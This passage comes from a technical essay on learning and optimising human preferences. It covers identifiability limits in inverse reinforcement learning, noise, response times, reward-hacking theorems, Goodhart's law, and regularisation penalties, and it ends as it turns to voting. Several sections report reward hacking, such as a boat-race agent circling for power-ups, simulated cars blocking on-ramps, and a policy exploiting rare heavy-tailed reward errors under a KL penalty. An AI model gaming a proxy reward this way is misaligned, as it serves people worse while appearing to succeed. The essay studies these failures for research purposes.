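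Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't solve this, because adding a large constant to every reward leaves a weak preference just as weak. Rewards of 100.01 for tea and 100 for coffee are large, but they lead to the same near-random choices. Skalse and Abate conclude that the theorem "applies very widely". Still, a minimum on the differences between rewards would exclude this case, since the two rewards differ by only 0.01.

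Preferences weak enough to be misread are uncommon, and they become rarer as the model improves. If the model's prediction can be off by one percentage point, a Bradley–Terry learner can get the direction of someone's preference wrong only if their rewards for tea and coffee differ by less than about 0.04. If these differences follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 3% of people fall in that range, and halving the modelling error halves the share. A mistake also does these people little harm, since they hardly mind which drink they get. The STARC distance doesn't reflect how small the harm is, because it rescales weak preferences to the same length as strong ones.

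In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that the counterexample lies close to the zero reward and that suitable assumptions about the true reward could exclude it. For the Boltzmann model with finitely many states and actions, it is enough to set a minimum and a maximum size for the reward function after removing the parts that don't affect behaviour. Different rewards then always produce different behaviour, and the rewards form a closed and bounded set, so a small enough change in behaviour can cause only a small change in the inferred reward. The maximum is needed because very strong preferences also make different rewards hard to tell apart from behaviour. People with rewards of 20, 10 and 0 for tea, coffee and water choose tea more than 99.99% of the time, and so do people with rewards of 20,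 0 and 10.

### Slightly wrong assumptions about delay and chance

Skalse and Abate's other negative results don't depend on weak preferences. A learner usually assumes a discount factor γ, which multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. They proved that even a tiny error in γ can ruin the inference.

In their example, a person can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. The learner assumes that γ is 0.99. Under that assumption, adding 0.99x to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting x from the reward for the next step doesn't change the person's behaviour, because the later loss is discounted to 0.99x and the two changes cancel. Every x therefore fits the behaviour equally well, and the learner can't tell which is right. But if the person's real γ is 0.98, the later loss is discounted to 0.98x, and stopping becomes more attractive by 0.01x. If x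 is 1,000, that is a change of 10, which could easily reverse the person's choice.

The same thing happens with a small mistake about probabilities. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability. Adding x to the reward for one place and subtracting x from the other doesn't change the average reward. If the real probabilities are 51% and 49%, the average changes by 0.02x.

Small noise in the person's rewards doesn't help here, because every true reward has such misleading alternatives. Skalse and Abate's 2024 theorem shows that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee nearly correct conclusions, however close it is to the real one, contrary to what they expected in 2023.

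Hong and colleagues, however, proved that a small error in the discount factor causes only a proportionally small divergence, which under their other assumptions limits the error in the reward. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues limit the size of every reward and assume a single best fit, while Skalse and Abate's theorem allows x to be as large as necessary. In the example with the stop, if every reward lies between −10 and 10, then x is at most 20 and the comparison shifts by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their result, but warn that the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

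Hong and colleagues' work therefore supports improving models of people, at least when the possible rewards are limited and can be distinguished using the data. Skalse and Abate's results show that an accurate model is not enough without such limits. Even with them, the guarantee can be weak in long tasks, because the effects of a wrong discount factor build up over many steps. In the gridworlds, with five actions and rewards of up to 4, Hong and colleagues' formula allows a divergence of about 95 when the assumed discount factor is 0.98 and the real one is 0.979. A divergence of 1 would already be large, so only the experiments are reassuring for tasks like these.

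## Values that behaviour cannot determine

The learners in the previous section started with a model of how people turn rewards into actions, even if it was slightly wrong. A learner without such a model would have to infer both the model and the rewards from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no one's behaviour alone can determine both.

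### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. The learner starts with the person's exact policy π, including what they would do in situations that never arise, and searches for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

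Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. They may be rational and prefer tea. They may prefer coffee but be "anti-rational", always picking the worst option. Or they may follow the rule "take tea" without caring what they drink. All three explanations predict the same choices, so observing more choices can't show which one is correct.

Every reward function fits every policy π, because some planner ignores the reward function and outputs π. An AI that acts on people's values therefore can't rule out a disaster. Whatever the AI does, its losses under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst outcomes, so at least one of these losses is half the gap or more.

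Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and believe, from the odds, that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would normally show which she wants, but only if we assume that she then acts to get it.

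Small noise doesn't remove this ambiguity, because it affects every policy, not just special cases. If noise changes the person's rewards or actions, the new policy has the same three kinds of explanation as the old one. For example, someone who chooses tea 73% of the time may be a Bradley–Terry chooser who values tea more by 1, or a chooser with the opposite tendency who values it less by 1. The zero point of a reward scale is also ambiguous in every case, but the ambiguity here can reverse which option the person seems to prefer.

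### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

Learners usually handle this sort of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, for example, but a smooth one is usually a better guess than an erratic one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't single out the true planner and reward. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair.

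The shortest program for a planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour needs only two more instructions to produce a very different pair. The first applies the planner to the reward function, which gives the person's policy. The second outputs a planner that always follows that policy, along with a reward function that is zero everywhere. A program describing the person as someone who follows rules and wants nothing is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program that fits. Similarly, a couple of minus signs turn a planner and reward function into an anti-rational planner and the opposite reward function, which fit the same behaviour. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, because the rule-following planner takes hardly more time to run than the policy itself.

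The proofs assume a programming language in which these steps are short. In some languages the true pair has the shortest description, but deliberately designing one would require already knowing the true pair.

These results show that bad explanations are nearly as simple as the best one, but not that the true explanation is more complex than the bad ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that it is. A true account of a person must specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple rule for separating mistakes from preferences.

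This argument has a gap, because the behaviour is complex as well as the true explanation. If people's actions really come from something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for their behaviour may compute both. The rule-following explanation would then be the true one with extra instructions. The argument may also rule out too much, since similar reasoning would apply to physics. The history of the universe can be split into laws and starting conditions in silly ways, such as a "law" that lists every event, yet a preference for simplicity has worked well for physicists.

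Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer to the first point is that the true pair also says which actions are mistakes, and this information has to come from somewhere. The comparison with physics is weaker, because a physicist who only wants to predict events can use any split that does so correctly, whereas an AI that acts on people's values needs the right one. The true explanation could still be the simplest, but it would be only a few symbols shorter than its opposite. Under the usual simplicity prior, which halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, a three-bit advantage gives odds of 8 to 1, and no amount of observation improves them.

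### Assumptions that observation can't supply

The remedy is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Even a weak one can help a lot. If we assume that people choose what they prefer more often than not, we can conclude that the tea drinker prefers tea. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

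Asking people what they want still requires assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour, and the learner needs a reason to treat it as sincere. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences teach a learner enough to use psychology papers and novels as evidence about what people want. In the pessimistic scenario, the examples don't generalise because biases and preferences are too entangled. Moral feelings about purity, for instance, reuse part of the emotion of disgust. A more intelligent learner wouldn't solve this, because the two categories would have no clear boundary.

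### When mistakes reveal strength

The Bradley–Terry model is a strong normative assumption. It says that people tend to choose what they prefer, and exactly how often they fail to. Once a learner accepts it, noise becomes useful. If a person picks A over B with probability p, the model implies that

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Someone who picks tea over water 73% of the time and water over coffee 52.5% of the time values tea 1 more than water, and water 0.1 more than coffee. If they never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only that they prefer tea to water and water to coffee.

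The strengths matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a machine must serve this person either water or a drink chosen by a coin toss between tea and coffee. The toss gains 1 or loses 0.1 relative to water, so it is better by 0.45 on average. If the two percentages were swapped, the toss would be worse by 0.45 on average, even though the person would still rank the drinks in the same order.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. With unlimited data, such noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every possible step, while error-free comparisons leave at least the scale undetermined and sometimes reveal only an order. Error-free choices can reveal relative strengths if they include gambles. The person above would be indifferent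 between water and a gamble that gives a 1-in-11 chance of tea and otherwise gives coffee, which shows that the difference in value between tea and water is ten times that between water and coffee.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an extreme example of how mistakes can help reveal what a person values. One option is worth 0 and the other is worth some unknown whole number from 1 upwards. A rational person always takes the second option, so their choices reveal nothing about its value. A Bradley–Terry chooser takes it with a different probability for each value, so the exact probability identifies the value. Estimating that probability can take a lot of data. If the value is 10, the person errs about once in 22,000 choices, and if it is 11, about once in 60,000.

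There is therefore a best amount of noise. Let β multiply every reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, so that a higher β means fewer mistakes. The earlier figure of about 2,000 choices for estimating a difference of 1 to within 0.1 assumes a β of 1. The same accuracy takes about 900 choices when β is 2.4, at which the person errs 8% of the time, but about 85,000 when β is 10. These figures assume that the learner knows β.

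Chan and colleagues also simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. The learner knew exactly which irrationality each person had. Seven of the eight, at some level of severity, let the learner infer rewards better than it could from a rational person. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses.

In a driving simulation, the learner had to infer which of four weights a driver put on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so their behaviour gave almost no information about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour gave about half of the information needed to identify the weight.

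The benefit depends on the learner knowing how people are irrational. When it wrongly treated biased people as merely noisy, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did better when it knew the type of bias, even without knowing the exact degree. The experimenters chose both the rewards and the biases in these simulations, which avoided the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

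### What noise leaves undetermined

Even with a perfect Boltzmann-rational model, a learner that sees only a person's policy can't fully determine their reward function. Skalse and colleagues proved that the learner can't tell from the policy how reward is divided between successive steps or between the possible outcomes of a chance event. As the previous section showed, these two ambiguities cause trouble when the learner is wrong about delay or chance. They are harmless if the learner is right about both and nothing changes.

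Values that behaviour cannot determine matter if the learned reward is used somewhere new. Suppose a café sells water and a mystery cup, which contains tea or coffee with equal probability. A customer's choices show a learner that the cup is worth 1 more than water on average. Tea and coffee may each be worth 1 more than water, or one may be worth 11 more and the other 9 less. If the café starts filling every cup with tea, the learner cannot tell whether the customer will prefer it to water. The learner could find out if the café sold tea separately.

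The ambiguity is worse for people who discount the future hyperbolically, that is, who are especially impatient about short delays. Such a person may prefer one biscuit today to two tomorrow, but two in 31 days to one in 30. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a learner generally can't identify the best policy for people who discount in such ways from their behaviour, even if it knows how they discount.

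### When the amount of noise is unknown

Choices determine only the product of β and the difference in rewards. A person who picks tea over coffee 73% of the time may value tea by 1 more, with β = 1, or by 0.1 more, with β = 10. If β is unknown but the same for all of a person's choices, the learner can still work out the ratios between reward differences. These ratios are enough to decide about the coin toss between tea and coffee, but not to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's.

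Suppose Ann picks tea 95% of the time, Ben picks coffee 73% of the time, and they must share a pot. If both have a β of 1, Ann's preference has a strength of 3 and Ben's has a strength of 1, so tea is better overall. But if Ben is careless and has a β of 1/4, his preference has a strength of 4, so coffee is better.

Pooling people's answers loses even more information. If 73% of a crowd's choices are for tea, everyone may value tea more than coffee by 1 and sometimes choose coffee by mistake. Or 73% of the people may always choose tea and the rest always coffee, in which case nobody made a mistake and the percentage doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers their drink.

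What choices reveal also depends on the form of the noise. If a person presses the wrong button 27% of the time whatever the options are, their choices reveal only how they rank the options. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result for noisy comparisons relies very heavily on the precise structure of the noise. More comparisons won't always reveal that structure. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices between pairs can't show whether a person's rewards for different options fluctuate together. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose either option from any pair among green tea, black tea and coffee. If the three rewards fluctuate independently and equally, the person picks coffee from all three a third of the time. If the rewards for the two teas rise and fall together, the person picks coffee half the time. Asking people to choose the best of three options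 can therefore reveal what pairwise choices can't.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times offer another clue. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model in which evidence drifts randomly until it reaches one of two barriers, at a and −a. The average speed of the drift is the difference in rewards, d. The probability of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

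$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2ad}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{a\tanh(ad)}{d}.$$

If a is 1, people with d = 5 and d = 10 both choose the better option more than 99.99% of the time, but the person with d = 10 takes half as long on average. Sawarni and colleagues proved that when rewards are estimated from choices alone, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that also using response times reduces this to polynomial growth.

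*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) goes further, claiming that binary choices make it impossible to adapt to new people even with unlimited data. But the theorem concerns a one-layer neural network that averages a person's choices and applies a fixed linear formula. The true relationship is curved, so the formula is wrong for some people. Under the Bradley–Terry model that the paper uses, enough varied choices do determine a person's preferences, and a method that can handle the curve could recover them.

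Response times also vary for reasons unrelated to preference, such as reading speed. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only between answers from the same person, and uses only their order. In tests with simulated choices and times, the method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry learner while using 61–83% as much data.

Even exact response times wouldn't show whether Ann or Ben cares more. In the drift model, doubling a person's reward differences, barriers and random fluctuations leaves every choice and response time unchanged. Sawarni and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by fixing the size of the fluctuations, which in effect assumes they are the same size for everyone.

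## Optimising a reward that is slightly wrong

The learners in the last two sections learn a reward function that is, at best, close to what people want. A system that optimises this reward looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Researchers call the imperfect reward a proxy, and they call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy gives bad results by the true reward. In one boat-racing game, for example, an AI learned to circle endlessly collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

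A 2022 theorem implies that almost any error in a proxy reward makes hacking possible. Noise doesn't weaken this result, but its definition of hacking includes even trivial disagreements between the proxy and the true reward. Whether a small error does real harm depends on where the error lies and how hard the system optimises the proxy.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. In symbols, the set of available policies must contain some π and π′ with

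$$J_1(\pi')>J_1(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi')<J_2(\pi).$$

A pair of rewards is obviously unhackable if both rank all the policies in the same order (they are equivalent) or if one gives every policy the same total (it is trivial). Skalse and colleagues proved that these are the only unhackable pairs if the set of policies includes at least one policy along with every policy sufficiently similar to it (that is, if it contains an open set).

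The proof relies on the expected total reward being linear in the visit counts. Each reward function can be treated as an arrow in the space of visit counts, standardised to length 1 as for the STARC distance. A small step d in the visit counts then changes the two totals in proportion to R₁·d and R₂·d. If d points along R₁ − R₂, these changes are proportional to 1 − R₁·R₂ and R₁·R₂ − 1. Because R₁·R₂ is less than 1 for any two different arrows of length 1, the first total rises and the second falls. An open set of policies always allows a small enough step in this direction. The only exceptions are identical arrows, which make the rewards equivalent, and a trivial reward, whose arrow has length zero and can't be rescaled.

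Suppose someone's true rewards for tea, water and coffee are 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy differs only in giving water 1.1. Both rewards rank the drinks in the same order. But a gamble with a 52% chance of tea and a 48% chance of coffee is worth 1.04 under both, which is more than water's true reward and less than its proxy reward. The person therefore prefers the gamble, but a system optimising the proxy would choose water. If a system can randomise, any error in the relative strength of preferences reverses some comparison.

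Restricting the system to good policies doesn't help. The set of policies whose proxy reward is within a small ε of the best contains an open set, and so does the set of almost deterministic policies.

### A robot that cleans three rooms

If the system has only finitely many policies, other unhackable pairs can exist. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that chooses which rooms to clean out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true rewards are [1, 1, 1], but the proxy is [1, 1, 0] because the owner didn't mention the kitchen. This pair is unhackable on the eight possible plans. One plan scores higher than another on the proxy only if it cleans more of the attic and bedroom, and its true reward is then at least as high, even if it leaves the kitchen dirty.

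Now suppose a small error raises the proxy's reward for cleaning the bedroom to 1.01. The proxy then gives a higher reward for cleaning the bedroom alone than for cleaning the attic and kitchen, which earns 1. The owner values the attic and kitchen at 2 and the bedroom at 1, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. It was unhackable before only because the proxy rewarded these two plans equally. Adding independent Gaussian noise of equal size to all three proxy rewards makes the pair hackable about 80% of the time, however small the noise.

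Noise helped in elections because the bad cases were isolated ties surrounded by good cases, but here the good cases are isolated. If the robot can randomise, the only non-trivial unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and even the slightest noise almost certainly makes such a proxy hackable.

### How much harm a small angle does

The error in the bedroom's reward does no harm in practice, because the robot's best plan under the proxy is still to clean the attic and bedroom, with the kitchen optional. The two rewards rank only one of the 28 pairs of plans differently, and the proxy's values for that pair differ by only 0.01.

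Geometry gives a more general measure. If two reward arrows are 1° apart, they disagree about 1/180 of random directions, or 0.6%. The disagreements are also mild. A step that doesn't lower the proxy can lower the true reward by at most sin 1°, or 1.7%, of what the worst step of the same length could. It follows that a system that fully optimises the proxy loses at most

$$\sin\theta \times \lVert R\rVert \times D$$

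of true reward, where θ is the angle between the rewards, ‖R‖ is the length of the true reward's arrow, and D is the greatest distance between the visit counts of any two policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proved a general result of this kind for the STARC distance, which bounds the worst possible loss from both above and below.

The hacking theorem therefore depends on requiring that the proxy never reverse any comparison, even slightly. Skalse and colleagues accept that this is arguably too strict, and suggest ignoring reversals that lower the true reward by less than some ε or that a system is unlikely to meet. They also point out that the definition is symmetric, although the two kinds of disagreement are not equally worrying. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its proxy undervalues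 doing so.

Larger errors fairly often make further optimisation counterproductive. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, on proxies that mixed the true reward with an unrelated random one in varying proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder. The best policy for any reward lies at a corner of the polytope of visit counts. Turning the reward arrow slightly usually leaves the same corner best, but beyond some critical angle a different corner becomes best, and the true reward there can be much lower.

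### Slightly wrong models of the world

A system that plans ahead also needs a world model, which gives the probability of each outcome of each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the hacking theorem to errors in these models. It calls two world models exploitable if some policy is better than another under the first model but worse under the second. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every pair of models is exploitable unless the two are equivalent or one is trivial.

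The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because changing the world model changes the visit counts. The new proof uses the way the expected total changes with the policy. If the total rises in some direction under one model and falls under the other, a small step in that direction gives an exploiting pair. If there is no such direction anywhere in an open set, the two models must rank all policies alike, because the expected total is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour on a small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

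*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also corrects Skalse and colleagues' theorem about finite sets of policies. They claimed that every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable partner that isn't equivalent to it. For example, [1, 1, 0] is such a partner for [1, 1, 1]. Their proof gradually turns the true reward towards its opposite and stops when two policies first become newly tied. This fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line. Suppose a robot can mop 0%, 50% or 100% of the time. Every reward function rises, falls or stays constant along this line, so when any two policies tie, all three do, and the resulting proxy is trivial. The theorem is correct once it excludes this case.

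Even the corrected guarantee fails for world models. In the counterexample, every world model ranks the three policies in the same order, so no non-equivalent pair exists. This failure is less alarming than it sounds, because the shared ranking also leaves nothing to exploit.

The more useful result relaxes the exact demand. Two world models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies and each model puts the difference at more than ε. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event after any one action. With a discount factor γ, a system looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The models are not ε-exploitable as long as this number is at most

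$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If δ is 0.001 and ε is 1 (the maximum reward per step), the safe horizon is about 32 steps. Over 100 steps, the same model error allows disagreements of up to 9 points out of a possible 100. As a rule of thumb, the largest possible disagreement grows with the square of the horizon, so it rises from about 100δ at γ = 0.9 to about 10,000δ at γ = 0.99.

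The bound is tight, and the case that attains it is robust to small noise in the probabilities. A machine earns 1 per step until it breaks. One button is safe and the other breaks the machine 1% of the time, but the world model has them swapped. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, a system that relies on the model earns about 50 instead of 100. The result is much the same if the real risk is 0.9% or 1.1%, so the failure occurs across a region of cases. The remedy is a better model or a shorter horizon.

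### Small average errors and large losses

A small angle between rewards is also less reassuring in large problems. Suppose a system can give any of a million answers, half with a true reward of 1 and half with a true reward of −1. The proxy matches the true reward except that it gives one of the bad answers a reward of 2. The two rewards are only 0.17° apart and disagree on 0.1% of random directions, yet the answer with the highest proxy reward is one of the worst. The geometric limit on the loss is about 4, which is uninformative because the best and worst answers differ by only 2.

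Small noise doesn't remove this failure either. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every proxy reward, the flawed answer still has a reward of about 2, while the highest reward among the other answers is about 1.5.

The outcome depends on how hard the system optimises. If it generates 20 random answers and gives the one with the highest proxy reward, it almost always gives a good answer and gives the flawed one about once in 50,000 times. If it picks the best of a million random answers, it gives the flawed one 63% of the time. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that when a system picks the best of n answers ("best-of-n"), the loss of true reward can grow roughly as the proxy's typical error times √n. The proxy doesn't reveal this loss, because the chosen answer has a higher proxy reward than a random one in n/(n + 1) of comparisons.

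Testing the proxy on a sample of ordinary answers would probably miss the flaw. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made, even as optimisation concentrates on the answers whose rewards are most overestimated. Those answers may have been rare or absent in the original data.

The proxy's root-mean-square error in this example is 0.003. If every answer had an independent Gaussian error of that size, the largest of a million errors would be about 0.015, and the top answer would still be good. The damage comes from concentrating the error in one place. Some ordinary kinds of random error are concentrated in this way, so the damage can occur without an adversary or very bad luck.

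### When random error is enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward of an answer as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is a random error. The paper examines what happens to V as a system selects for higher and higher U. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

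The result depends on the tail of the error, or how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. An error is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Incomes and financial losses are often heavy-tailed, and a single extreme value can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. The table compares two kinds of error with mean 0 and variance 3, one Gaussian and one heavy-tailed (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). The true values are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and independent of the error.

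| Proxy reward of the answer | Average true value, Gaussian error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 0.13 |

With Gaussian error, an answer with a very high proxy reward probably has both a high true value and a large error, so stronger selection keeps improving the true value. With heavy-tailed error, the most likely explanation for a very high reward is an ordinary answer with an enormous error. Kwa and colleagues proved that in such cases the average true value falls back to that of an unselected answer as selection gets stronger. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and the true values have no upper bound, the average true value grows without limit.

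The failure occurs on average, and independent random error with no bias causes it without any adversary. Smoothed analysis therefore offers no protection against it.

Developers of language models try to limit such failures by penalising departures from the original model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model to maximise a proxy reward learned from people's judgements, minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. It behaves normally almost all the time but very rarely gives an answer with a huge error. With the heavy-tailed error in the table, a model that gives answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises its average proxy reward by about 15 at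 a divergence of 0.15. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, it gets the same increase at a divergence of only 0.0003.

Kwa and colleagues then tested an open reward model, Starling 7B, for heavy tails. The rewards it gave to 16,000 texts from a chatbot were roughly Gaussian. They also searched for sequences of tokens with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, but a sample of 16,000 texts reveals little about rewards that occur less than once in 16,000 texts, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Reward models built since could also behave differently.

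Light tails don't guarantee safety if the error depends on the true value. Suppose the true values are Gaussian with variance 1, and the proxy makes errors only on mediocre answers, those with true values between −1 and 1. Its errors there are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. The highest proxy rewards then go almost entirely to mediocre answers, because errors can raise only their rewards. The average true value of the top answers tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, but their point stands because further selection stops helping.

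El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show how dependence between the true value and the error can produce the strong form. In their example, the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors tend to fall on the worst answers, so the true value falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is lighter. But if the true value and the error are jointly Gaussian and the true value varies more than the error, optimising the proxy keeps raising the true value, even when the two are correlated.

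### Hacking as doing worse than before

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject Skalse and colleagues' definition as too restrictive to describe realistic proxies. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before RLHF. They count a proxy as acceptable if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They define hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that yields less true reward than the base policy.

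By this definition, the robot with the slightly wrong bedroom reward is not hacking if its base policy is to clean rooms at random, since it cleans at least two of the three rooms. The system that picks the flawed answer out of a million is hacking, even though the correlation between its proxy and the true reward is above 0.99999 over random answers.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a guarantee. Let G be the gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ the gain in proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

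$$G\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}}\right]-1.$$

Here μ is the share of a policy's visits that go to each combination of situation and action. The quantity χ² is zero if the new policy has the same shares as the base policy, and becomes very large if the new policy concentrates on combinations the base policy rarely visits.

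In the example with a million answers, √(1 − r²) is 0.003. A policy that always gives the flawed answer has a χ² of about a million, so its true gain is guaranteed to be at least 2 − 0.003 × 1,000 = −1, and it is exactly −1. A policy that chooses at random among the answers with a proxy reward of at least 1 has a χ² of about 1, so its true gain is at least 0.997. It gives the flawed answer once in half a million times.

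A penalty on χ² also prevents the heavy-tailed exploit that defeats the usual penalty. The policy that selects outputs with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases has a divergence of 0.15 but a χ² of about 90,000. For the policy that selects outputs with errors above a million, the divergence falls to 0.0003, while χ² rises to about 90 million. The χ² penalty only gives this protection if the error has finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack.

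This kind of penalty is closely linked to smoothed analysis. If no visit is more than K times as frequent under a policy as under the base policy, χ² is at most K − 1. Haghtalab and colleagues place the same condition on their adversary, but with the uniform distribution in place of the base policy. The penalty therefore forces the optimiser to behave like a smoothed adversary.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the true reward was shorter journeys for everyone, and the proxy was average speed. Self-driving cars that optimised the proxy without a penalty blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. Their true reward was about 25 times worse than that of ordinary driving, whereas with the best penalty it was about twice as good. In their RLHF experiment, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty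 and rose to 16.9 with one. (A larger reward model stood in for the true reward here, so this experiment doesn't show whether people would have preferred the answers.)

The guarantee depends on r, which nobody can calculate exactly without knowing the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, respond by training a policy to do well under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. In their experiments, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But if the base policy never visits some situation, the correlation does not limit the error there, and the worst true reward can be arbitrarily bad. Both guarantees therefore cover only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes visits, which excludes any entirely new strategy.

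## Combining preferences by voting

The last three sections mostly treated the true reward as one person's. Developers train AI systems on judgements from many people who disagree, so they need a rule for turning those judgements into one ranking of answers. Voting theorists have proved that no such rule can have every attractive property. Noise almost removes one of these impossibilities, but the most famous one survives it.

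### Arrow's theorem

Suppose voters rank three or more options, and a rule uses their rankings to determine which option in each pair the group prefers. Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all four of the following conditions. The group's preferences must never form a circle (transitivity). If every voter prefers a to b, so must the group (unanimity). The group's preference between a and b must depend only on how each voter ranks a against b, not on where anyone puts c (independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA). No voter may be a dictator, whose ranking the group always copies.

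*A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) builds on a proof by Salvador Barberà that shows where the bad case comes from. A voter is pivotal for a pair of options if, for some votes by the others, that voter's preference between the two decides the group's. Every pair has a pivotal voter because, if voters switch one at a time from preferring b to preferring a, unanimity forces the group to switch at some point too.

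Suppose Ann is pivotal for a against b, and Ben is pivotal for b against c. Everyone else's votes can be chosen so that Ann decides the first pair and Ben the second. If Ann keeps c at one end of her ranking and Ben keeps a at one end of his, they can still decide their own pairs, while the group's choice between a and c stays fixed. They can then vote so that the group's three pairwise choices form a cycle. The group can avoid this only if one voter is the only pivotal voter for every pair, which makes that voter a dictator.

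This argument guarantees only one bad profile. Each voter can rank three options in six ways, so n voters give 6ⁿ profiles. With 1,000 voters, Arrow's theorem alone leaves open the possibility of a fair rule that fails on just one of the 6¹⁰⁰⁰ profiles.

### Whether noise removes the cycles

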